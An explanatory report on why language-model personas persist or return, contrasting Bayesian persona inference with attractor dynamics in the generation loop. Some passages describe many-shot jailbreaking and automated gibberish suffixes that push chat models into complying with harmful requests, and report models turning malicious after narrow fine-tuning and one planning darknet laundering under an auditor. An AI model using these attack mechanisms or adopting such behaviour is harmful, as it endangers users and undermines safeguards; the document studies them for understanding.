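# Why Language-Model Personas Persist or Return: Bayesian Updating versus Attractor Dynamics

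## What persona stability is and what has to be explained

Persona stability is the tendency of a large language model to keep writing as the same character. A chatbot that has written twenty replies as a gruff ship's captain will usually write the next one in the same voice. If a user breaks the scene with a question about tax law, the chatbot often returns to the captain's voice a few replies later. There are two main explanations. On the Bayesian account, a model's output reflects a probability distribution over who is writing, and each new stretch of text shifts that distribution. On the attractor account, a model that keeps receiving its own output as input tends to settle into certain personas, as a marble rolling in a bowl settles at the bottom.

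### How a model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, called the context. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

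Suppose a story breaks off at "The captain turned and", and the model gives "said" a probability of 30% and "growled" 10%. If it happens to sample "growled", that word becomes part of the next input, with the same status as the words a human typed, and rough speech becomes more probable than it would have been after "said". This process, in which a model's output becomes part of its next input, is called the generation loop, and it means that one chance draw can affect all the text that follows.

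In a chat product, a program interleaves the user's messages with the model's replies, hides the labels that mark who is speaking, and feeds the whole transcript back into the model at every turn. When the model writes its tenth reply, the input contains its previous nine. The network's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during the conversation. Whatever keeps a persona going must therefore be in the weights, which are the same for every user, or in the transcript, which differs between users. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about how the weights and the transcript combine.

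### Why one model can write as many personas

In this report, a persona is the character a model is writing as. A reader can recognise it by a stable pattern of traits, style and claims about itself. The claims count as much as the style. If a sea captain says he was born in Hull in one reply and mentions his training data in the next, the model has slipped out of the persona, even if the captain still talks like a sailor.

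Language models can write in the voices of many personas because their training text has many authors. In pre-training, the first stage, developers train a network to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, uses a short story to show what good prediction requires. Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he is applying for the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a forum likewise requires modeling the people involved. The essay compares the trained network to an author who can draw on a large cast of characters.

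Shanahan and colleagues prefer to speak of a simulator and its simulacra, the characters that exist only while the simulator runs. They add that the model does not choose one character at the start and stick to it, which matters a good deal for the Bayesian account. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. The chatbot never settled on one object during the questioning, and each answer only narrowed the set of objects consistent with the transcript. (Shanahan and colleagues point out that the effect would disappear if the model noted down an object in a hidden monologue, and many current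 chat models do write hidden reasoning before they answer.) On this view, the transcript also narrows down the possible personas without necessarily leaving only one.

One way to tell which persona a model is writing as is to assign it a role and grade how fully its answers take on that role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did this for three models, using 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and five system prompts for each role (a system prompt is an instruction placed ahead of the conversation). It used 240 questions that should get different answers from different characters, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The grades ranged from refusing the role, or not really taking it on, to assuming it fully and never mentioning being an AI. In between were replies in which the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. A yes-or-no measure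 of whether a persona "switched" would hide these intermediate cases.

### Base models, chat models and the default assistant

A base model is a network that has only been pre-trained. It continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells the case of a user who asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The second prompt had changed the kind of document the model was continuing.

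A base model can act as a rough assistant if its context looks like a conversation with one. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt of this kind, made up of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Developers now go further and adjust the model's weights through post-training, which rewards helpful and accurate replies and discourages harmful ones. The result is a chat model. The default assistant is the persona that post-training makes a chat model adopt when nothing else is specified. It has a manner and a set of preferences, and it usually says that it is an AI.

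Post-training does not erase the underlying text predictor, and the default assistant can disappear when the chat format is removed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that set out a conversation. The model continued the line as though it were a field in a programming notebook's data file, and wrote no poem.

The separation isn't clean, though, because post-training also changes what the model writes outside the assistant's turn. In another test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant code for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the user's message just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across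 50 variants of the set-up, the chat model leaned the same way, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their picture of a selected character is, partly because of results like this one.

### The vocabulary of the two accounts

In the Bayesian account, a prior is the probability a model assigns to each persona before it reads the context, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, works through an example from medical screening. A disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test detects it in 99% of those who have it but wrongly flags 2% of those who don't. Someone picked at random has a 0.5% prior probability of having the disease, which rises to a posterior of about 20% after a positive result. The result multiplies the odds of disease by roughly fifty,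 but the person is still probably healthy. If a chat model's default assistant persona starts out far more probable than its rivals, it can likewise remain the most probable after a passage that strongly favours one of them.

Multiplying odds is awkward over a long text, so it helps to take logarithms. The log-odds of two personas is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and independent evidence adds to it. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, Andrew and Betty are equally likely to be collecting a visitor from the airport. The car is blue, which is twice as likely if Andrew is driving; it is already waiting, which is twice as likely if Betty is; and the driver honks, which is four times as likely if Betty is. Counting each factor of two as one bit, the visitor starts at 0 and adds −1, +1 and +2. The total is +2 bits in Betty's favour, which is odds of four to one,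 or a probability of 80%.

The sum is valid only if the clues are independent once the driver is fixed. If everyone who arrived early also honked, the visitor would learn nothing new from the honk, and including it would count the early arrival twice. Sentences in one transcript may violate this condition too, because a model wrote many of them with the earlier ones in its context.

The attractor account borrows from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a set of states that a system returns to from nearby states. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls back when pushed a little way up the side. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares a basin to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs towards the lowest point. Rain that falls just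 across the ridge ends up in another river. For a language model, the state is the transcript so far, or some summary of it, such as how strongly the latest replies express a given persona.

In *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985), Milnor found "no agreement as to the most useful definition" and objected to one definition because it counted a point as an attractor even if nothing was drawn to it. In his example, a point is surrounded by ever smaller rings. Anything on a ring stays where it is, and anything between two rings drifts slightly outwards but can't cross the next one. A state that starts near the central point therefore remains near it for ever without being drawn to it. Similarly, a marble on a flat table stays where someone leaves it, and after a push it stops somewhere else and stays there. A persona that merely continues while nobody disturbs it could be like this marble or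 like a marble in a bowl.

Writing about language models tends to blur this distinction, and "attractor" often means little more than "something that happens often". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, are more careful than most. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, found that each model's conversations ended in a region of their own, and called those regions "attractor-like" by analogy. The runs started from a shared opening and drifted to a usual destination, which shows convergence but leaves open whether a settled conversation would return to its region if pushed out of it. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on chatbots that turn into the opposite of their intended character, uses "attractor" for a state that a chatbot never leaves once it has entered it. The proper term for that is an absorbing state,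 which need not draw in conversations from outside it.

### Three observations to explain

**Personas return after a disturbance.** When a user interrupts a character with an unrelated request, or inserts a line the character would never say, the replies change for a while. Then the earlier persona comes back, often without anyone asking for it. It may be a persona the conversation established or the default assistant.

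**Personas give way suddenly under growing pressure.** When a user pushes a model away from its persona a little harder at each turn, the replies hardly change for many turns. Then, within a turn or two, the model switches to a different persona.

**The effect of many examples follows a power law.** The examples, called shots, are exchanges placed in the context in which a persona behaves in a certain way. Many-shot jailbreaking uses them to weaken a model's refusals. Researchers measure the effect of the shots by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a further response of the same kind. NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the response, so a lower NLL means a more probable response. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the NLL by the same factor, so going from 10 shots to 20 reduces the NLL by the same proportion as going from 100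 to 200.

### What would make one explanation better than another

Both accounts can easily explain all three of these after the fact, but such explanations don't test the accounts because they can be adjusted to fit whether or not the persona returns. If it returns, a Bayesian can say that its prior was high, and a defender of attractors can say that the disturbance did not push the conversation out of the basin. If it doesn't, they can say that the prior was lower, or the basin narrower, than it looked.

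An explanation is stronger if it predicts the size of an effect before anyone measures it. Someone who has seen the effect of 10 and 20 shots should be able to use the explanation to predict the effect of 200, then test that prediction. Predicting only that the effect will grow provides little support, since nearly any explanation would predict that.

The number of parameters fitted to the data also matters. A simple power law has two, a starting size and an exponent. A Bayesian account that gives every persona its own prior and every type of sentence its own weight has many, as does an attractor account that can add a new basin for each model and topic. With enough free parameters, either account could fit almost any curve, so a close fit would be weak evidence that the account is right.

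The third standard is that an explanation should rule out some possible observations. If the pieces of evidence in a context are independent, the Bayesian account adds up their contributions, so their order can't matter. A model whose persona depended on that order would count against this version of the account. If the persona is a true attractor, a small push can't have a lasting effect. A persona that stayed slightly altered after every small push would instead behave like the marble on the table.

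Because the two accounts overlap, some results can't distinguish them. A model that updates a distribution over personas, samples a sentence from it, and then updates on that sentence already runs in a loop. The attractor account adds something only if there is a pull towards certain personas that this updating alone would not produce.

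## The Bayesian account: the model infers which persona is writing

On the Bayesian account, a persona persists because the transcript contains evidence about who is writing it. After twenty replies in a sea captain's voice, the captain is by far the most likely author of the next one, and a single question about tax law does little to change that. Because what comes next depends on who is writing, a model that predicts text well will stay in character without a separate mechanism for doing so.

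### From worked examples to hidden authors

The argument grew out of a puzzle about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the puzzle with a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off at "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large base model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to complete lists of this kind.

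Their explanation is that every training document has a hidden "concept" that stays constant throughout the document and governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, the nationality usually follows the name and the occupation follows the nationality. A model that recognises a biography early will predict the rest better, so training rewards that recognition. The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi is an odd document, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But within each example a nationality follows a name, which is evidence that the concept is a biography.

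Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's top prediction becomes correct as the number of examples grows. For each wrong concept, they divide the prompt's probability under that concept by its probability under the right one, take the logarithm, and average it over the examples. If the average settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This happens when each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof also assumes that the right concept occurred in the training data and that the model learned the training distribution perfectly.

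To test the idea, they generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. In this setting, then, the network seems to use the examples to identify a concept it already learned in training, and it can't learn a new one from them.

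### The mixture and the log-odds

To get from concepts to personas, let the hidden variable be the character who is writing. Write x for the context, w for a possible next token and k for a persona. The model's prediction is then a mixture:

P(w | x) = Σₖ P(w | x, k) · P(k | x)

Each persona predicts the next token differently, and the model averages these predictions, weighting each by the persona's posterior probability. Suppose that, given the context, the captain has a posterior probability of 90% and the default assistant 10%. The captain would open a reply with "Aye" 50% of the time, and the assistant would do so 1% of the time. The model then gives "Aye" a probability of about 45%. If it samples that word, the captain's posterior rises to 99.8%, and the reply will almost certainly continue in the captain's voice.

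Bayes' rule supplies the weights. The posterior P(k | x) equals P(k) · P(x | k) / P(x), and the term P(x) is the same for every persona, so it cancels when one posterior is divided by another. For the assistant A and a rival R:

P(A | x) / P(R | x) = [P(A) / P(R)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | R)]

Now split the context into exchanges x₁ … xₙ. The probability of the whole context under a persona is the product of the probabilities of the exchanges, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

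log-odds = log [P(A) / P(R)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, A) / P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, R)]

The log-odds are the log prior odds plus one log likelihood ratio for each exchange. In this form the sum is correct even if the exchanges depend on one another, because each ratio allows for the earlier text. An exchange that merely repeats a previous one is easy to predict whoever is writing, so its ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm adds almost nothing. If the exchanges are independent once the persona is fixed, the earlier text drops out of the ratios and each exchange adds an amount of its own. (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from the same sum, with the rival defined as everything that is not the persona in question.)

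Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant, and each independent exchange in the context is three times as probable under the rival.

| Contrary exchanges | Odds, assistant to rival | Probability of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 99 to 3 | 97% |
| 2 | 99 to 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 99 to 27 | 79% |
| 4 | 99 to 81 | 55% |
| 5 | 99 to 243 | 29% |
| 6 | 99 to 729 | 12% |

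Each contrary exchange triples the odds of the rival persona relative to the assistant. After four exchanges those odds have grown by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, and the assistant is still more probable. After a fifth they have grown by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and the rival is more probable. Every exchange moves the log-odds by the same amount, but the first lowers the assistant's probability by two percentage points and the fifth lowers it by 26, so someone watching only the replies would see a persona that barely changes at first and then changes much more.

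The same numbers explain why a persona comes back after an interruption. After two contrary exchanges, the probability of the assistant persona is still 92%, so the next reply will most likely be in its voice even if the last two were out of character. Two exchanges that each favour the assistant by 3 to 1 would then restore the odds to 99 to 1. The assistant remains the most probable persona throughout, so the recovery requires no force pulling the conversation back.

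### Why training on prediction favours such a model

So far this only describes what a Bayesian predictor would do. There is a reason to expect a trained network to resemble one, because pre-training scores the network by the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token.

Suppose sailors wrote two thirds of the training documents with a certain opening, and clerks wrote the rest. The next word is "aye" in 60% of the sailors' documents and none of the clerks', so "aye" follows this opening 40% of the time. If all other words count as one alternative, a model that gives "aye" a probability of 40% has an average NLL of 0.67. A model that gives it 60%, as if every author were a sailor, averages 0.75. The 40% forecast has the lowest possible average NLL, and it equals the two personas' forecasts weighted by the probability of each persona given the opening.

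Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, study a case in which this argument is exact. They call the networks in this case Bayes-filtered transformers (a transformer is the type of network behind current language models). To produce each training sequence, software draws a hidden task from a known prior, then generates the sequence from that task. In the simplest version, the task is the bias of a coin and the sequence is a run of tosses. The network sees the tosses but never the bias. The prior makes strongly biased coins more common than fair ones. Under this prior, after h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + ½) / (n + 1). After five heads and one tail, it is 79%.

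For data of this kind, the Bayesian forecast minimises the expected NLL at every position. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, the network's predictions would therefore match the mixture formula exactly, whatever its internal workings. A real network's predictions only approximate the formula, even with coins.

Natural text comes with no such guarantee, because nobody drew the web's documents from a known prior over personas. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that any collection of token sequences can be described as the output of a process with hidden states, if the number of states can be infinite. An ideal predictor of web text would therefore always have something hidden to infer, but it could be a topic, a file format or a mixture of many things that doesn't resemble a character.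 So the Bayesian account of personas makes a claim about which hidden variables matter that doesn't follow from the mathematics of prediction.

Training also leaves a network's behaviour loosely determined in contexts that rarely occur. In one comparison by Xie and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one token at a time) predicted new text similar to their training data about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. On prompts made of 64 examples, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%. Evidently, two networks can predict ordinary documents almost equally well and still perform differently on an artificial one. A context with a hundred out-of-character exchanges is also artificial. Post-training further loosens the connection to Bayesian prediction, since it rewards replies that developers prefer, rather than only accurate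 prediction. Baker and colleagues accept that real-world transformers approximate the mixture "at best loosely".

### Belief states inside small transformers

A network might predict like a Bayesian without representing any probabilities over hidden causes. Shai and colleagues looked for those probabilities inside transformers. They trained one on sequences from Mess3, a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. An ideal observer of the tokens holds a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach by updating on Mess3 sequences form a fractal.

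After each token, the transformer has an internal state of 64 numbers (its residual stream, the running store that every layer reads from and adds to). Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a plane in this 64-dimensional space where the points lined up with the ideal observer's beliefs, and the fractal was visible in it. A regression with so many inputs can produce a pattern that isn't there, so they ran two checks. A plane fitted on 20% of the data still placed the other 80% well, and the fractal collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. The fractal also emerged gradually in training, as the network's predictions improved.

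In Mess3, the belief state is closely tied to the next-token forecast, so the researchers may have decoded only the forecast. They also tested a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about this process, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only later in the sequence. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

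Decoding a belief doesn't show how the network computes it, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test the updating itself. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines this computation in one-layer transformers on the same Mess3 process. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, but only by adding up their separate contributions.

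They found that the network adapts the calculation to this limit. Attention starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and adds one correction for each earlier token, calculated as if the other tokens weren't there. This partial update has a different fractal from the ideal one. The next component of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transforms this into a close match to the full Bayesian pattern.

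The theory also predicts the network's attention weights. In a version of Mess3 where each hidden state has a 15% chance of switching to each of the other two, a token's influence should be multiplied by 0.55 with every step back, and the trained network's attention followed that curve closely. For versions that switch very often, the correct weights alternate between positive and negative. A single attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) can't produce negative weights, so the network should need two. Networks with one head did predict worse in these cases, and adding a second fixed the problem. These successful predictions are much better evidence than a fit made after the fact, at least for this process.

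It is unclear how far this result carries over to personas. These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and no one can calculate the ideal belief state for English prose to compare it with a network's. Mess3's hidden state also keeps changing, so old tokens rightly lose their influence, whereas if one character writes a whole document, the first page is as informative about that character as the last. Shai and colleagues come closest to discussing personas when they remark that the different users represented in training data resemble separate processes. A model reading a new text would have to infer both which user is writing and the current state of that user's process. They suggest that the theory should predict how quickly a model adapts to a user, but they did not test this.

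### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the Bayesian account for chat assistants. They propose that pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the character called "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs a request with a reply and acts as evidence, raising the weight of the hypotheses that would have predicted that reply and lowering the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the text of a conversation narrows further.

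In the log-odds formula, the prior at the start of a conversation is the posterior at the end of training. If a default assistant begins with odds of 99 to 1, those odds come from post-training.

If training examples are evidence about a character, training on one narrow behaviour should change other behaviours that go with the same sort of character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. In a related experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It claimed that the United States had 38 states, which has little connection to bird names except that the same kind of person would write both.

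A more revealing experiment keeps the code the same and changes the request. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious. On the Bayesian reading, insecure code that nobody requested suggests a saboteur, but a helpful programmer would also write it if asked, so the likelihood ratio moves close to 1 and the code provides little evidence of malice. The same reasoning applies to role-play. When a user asks for a sea captain, an obliging assistant would also write in a captain's voice, so twenty replies in that voice may be only weak evidence against the default assistant. That would make it easy for the assistant to return when the role-play ends.

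Some evidence suggests that training and context act on the same internal variables. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger when training made the model malicious. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers could increase or suppress the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified similar patterns for traits such as sycophancy, and showed that system prompts, examples in the context and further training all shift them. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones learned afterwards, in which case researchers would be more likely to find the kind that supports this account.

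They read many-shot jailbreaking as a plain case of updating, in which the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request. On this reading, the rival persona in the log-odds formula can be a separate character, like the captain, but it can also be another version of the assistant with the same name and manner and a different policy on harmful requests.

The Bayesian account explains other attacks less well. Zou and colleagues (2023) used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make chat models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see why gibberish should be evidence about anyone's character, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it is. They suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network that corrupt its portrayal of the assistant. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure,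 here's", and after such an opening a compliant character is the best guess. The Bayesian account therefore explains why the reply continues as it began, but not why the gibberish produced the opening.

Marks and colleagues also consider the stricter claim that fine-tuning a model only conditions it on evidence. They judge this too strong, partly because of results such as one in which a chat model leaned towards the coin-flip outcome its assistant persona would prefer, even when writing the user's turn.

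### What the account forbids

Treating cases that don't fit as faults brings back the worry that the account can be adjusted to fit anything. If a model abandons its persona after five contrary exchanges, a Bayesian can then say that the prior odds were 99 to 1. If it takes seven, the Bayesian can say they were 891 to 1.

A single curve can't settle the matter, but researchers could estimate the prior and the likelihoods separately. For the likelihood ratio, they could instruct a model to write as each of two personas, record the probability it gives to the same exchange each time, and divide one by the other. For the prior, they could adapt a method from Baker and colleagues, who had a trained network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 coin tosses from an empty context and treated the share of heads in each sequence as one draw from the network's prior. Baker and colleagues could then check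 the result against the prior that had generated the training data. Estimates for a chat model would be much rougher, because there is no agreed list of personas to count, and instructing a model to play a character may not make it certain that the character is writing. Even rough estimates, though, would commit a Bayesian to a crossover point before anyone ran the long conversation.

Once the prior and the strength of the evidence are fixed, the Bayesian account makes specific predictions. If each independent exchange favours the rival persona by 3 to 1, making the prior nine times stronger must delay the switch by exactly two exchanges. A given exchange must also shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the current odds, so five exchanges towards the rival and five equally strong ones back must return the odds to where they began. The account therefore excludes hysteresis, a dependence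 on history in which the pressure needed to switch a persona differs from the pressure needed to switch it back. It also implies that no amount of evidence can establish a persona with a prior of zero, though this restriction matters little for large models because their training data describes almost every kind of character.

Some evidence already counts against the prediction that the order of independent exchanges can't matter. Xie and colleagues put each of ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and found that a small transformer's accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because the joins between the examples carry some information, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor might be slightly sensitive to order, and the four-layer network approximated that ideal poorly. A defender who relies on the joins still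 needs to show by calculation that they could produce differences so large. Defenders who explain a failed prediction about chat models by saying that the exchanges weren't independent may well be right, but the account remains testable only if they say beforehand how strongly one exchange depends on another.

A Bayesian predictor's own next reply also can't make a persona more probable on average, because the current probability should already include any expected increase. Some replies will raise the persona's probability and others will lower it, but the average over everything the model might write must equal its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert priors, cites evidence that language models violate this property.

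## The attractor account: generation pulls text back to a persona

A Bayesian predictor's own replies leave the probability of each persona unchanged on average. On the attractor account, a real model's replies repeatedly shift that probability in the same direction. Suppose each reply in the captain's voice makes the next one very slightly more nautical. A reader wouldn't notice the change in a single exchange, but after fifty turns the accumulated changes may determine how the whole conversation sounds. Defenders of this account therefore study what happens to text when a model repeatedly processes its own output.

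### The generation loop as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule, the map, that turns each state into the next. For a chat model, the state is the visible context xₜ at turn t. The weights don't change during a conversation, so nothing else carries over from one turn to the next. The map has three parts. The model P turns the context into probabilities, a sampling rule S draws a reply rₜ from them, and an update rule U builds the next context:

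rₜ ~ S(P(· | xₜ)), xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, rₜ)

The sampling rule belongs in the definition because it can create a pull of its own. Suppose a model gives "Aye" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 40%. If the temperature, which controls randomness, is 1, the software draws the words in those proportions. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so "Aye" comes up 69% of the time. Over many turns, this favours whatever was already most likely.

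The update rule matters just as much. A chat program appends each reply to the transcript and may drop the oldest messages when the transcript gets too long, whereas a paraphrasing loop replaces the old text with the new text. An ordinary chat also receives outside input from the user at every turn. Researchers can remove that outside input by having a second copy of the model write the user's messages, which is called self-play.

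A transcript only grows, so it can never return to an earlier state. A claim about attractors in conversation therefore has to concern some summary of the transcript, such as the share of recent replies in the captain's voice. A good summary has to keep whatever determines the next step, and this share may not be enough. Two transcripts may have the same share even if one contains three replies and the other forty, and the same interruption could affect them very differently.

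### What an attractor claim needs

To show that a persona is an attractor, a researcher has to establish that:

- the map preserves it, so a context in that persona usually leads to another one in the same persona;
- nearby states return to it, so a conversation pushed slightly out of character moves back on average;
- its basin has a boundary, beyond which a push sends the conversation to some other persona.

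A toy loop shows how these conditions differ from mere persistence. A program writes replies in batches of a hundred, and each new reply copies the voice of one picked at random from the previous batch. If 60 replies are in the captain's voice and the rest in a clerk's, about 60 of the next hundred will be in the captain's voice too. The share has no tendency to rise or fall, so it is a martingale. Chance will still eventually carry it to 0% or 100%, where it stays, so every run ends in a single voice without any pull toward that voice.

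Now suppose each new reply copies the majority persona among three earlier replies. If the captain's share is s, the expected share in the next batch is 3s² − 2s³. A share of 60% grows to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, while a share of 40% shrinks to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%. The boundary between the two basins is at 50%. If someone replaces 20 replies in an all-captain batch with the clerk's, the captain's share returns to 90% and then 97%.

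Both loops end in one voice, so researchers can't distinguish them by the ending of a single run. They could compare many runs that start with the captain at 60%. About 60% of the runs will end with the captain if replies copy a single predecessor, and nearly all will if replies copy the majority. Researchers could also disturb a settled run and see whether it recovers. In real models, sampling occasionally produces an unlikely reply, so no persona is certain to persist. A defender of attractors can therefore claim only that departures are rare and that the conversation usually returns to the persona quickly.

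### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

A loop is easiest to study when each text replaces the last, because the loop's state can then repeat exactly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 human-written English sentences and fed each paraphrase back for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version in each round.

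Although a sentence can be rephrased in many ways, the wording tended to alternate between two forms over repeated rounds. GPT-4o mini, for example, wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", and then went back to "safeguard". Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each version with the one from two rounds earlier, with an exact repeat scoring 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A sentence that had stopped changing would also score 1, but versions from alternate rounds resembled each other more than they resembled the versions in between, which is evidence of a cycle.

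Such a loop must eventually repeat itself if the same input always produces the same output and the number of possible texts is finite. But that could take too long to observe, so a two-step cycle within 15 rounds is still informative. The procedure did favour such a cycle, because at every round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which reinforces typical wordings.

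The cycle survived when the researchers picked one of four differently worded instructions at random each round, and when they rotated between four models. Llama 3 8B also assigned increasingly high probability to the other models' successive paraphrases, which suggests that different models converge on similar wordings. But changing the instruction or the model alters the map from one paraphrase to the next without moving the text away from the cycle. To test for return, a researcher would have to rewrite a settled sentence and see whether the old pair of wordings came back.

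Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, in which a model favours certain wordings and amplifies them each round. They add that paraphrasing is reversible, because the earlier wording is always a valid paraphrase of the later one, and that this encourages stable cycles. They therefore expected cycles in other reversible tasks, and found scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. Some of the similarity comes from the tasks themselves, because a faithful translation back into English should resemble the earlier English text.

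The cycles are good evidence that a loop can pull text towards particular forms without accumulating evidence, since there was no growing transcript. They are weaker evidence about personas, because each sentence keeps its meaning and settles into its own pair of wordings, whereas a persona acting as an attractor must draw in conversations about many different subjects.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

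The best-known candidate for such a persona appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only a minimal instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". According to the model's system card (2025), 90–100% of these conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. In 200 such 30-turn conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. Anthropic called the state a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor".

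Open-ended conversations between two AIs all start in much the same way, so a common ending could reflect the common start. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an auditing program was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude began with plans for darknet servers and cryptocurrency laundering and ended with lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path. If there is a basin, it includes starting points far from the bliss state, although most tests did not reach that state within 50 turns.

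*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the state to small biases that accumulate, though it calls this "just a theory". It draws a comparison with an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then fed each copy back in, hundreds of times. The people in the pictures gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of black people, whoever they had been at first. The essay suggests that each copy added a bias towards depicting diversity that was too slight to notice in one image. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, and the model may have filled in the rest of that character as "kind of a hippie". This tendency doesn't show when Claude is answering a question about flatworm genetics, but two copies with nothing else to discuss can build on each other's hints.

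The explanation draws on both accounts, with a Bayesian-style inference about character creating the bias and the loop amplifying it. It doesn't specify how the amplification works. Suppose spiritual language starts at 1% of the conversation. If each turn adds one percentage point, it will reach 31% after 30 turns. If each turn increases it by a tenth of its current size, it will reach only 17% after 30 turns but 97% after 48. Neither process has to involve a restoring force. Once a steady drift has reached its limit, it does bring a disturbed conversation back there, but a push twice as large takes twice as long to undo. A restoring force grows with distance, so it undoes the larger push in less than twice the time.

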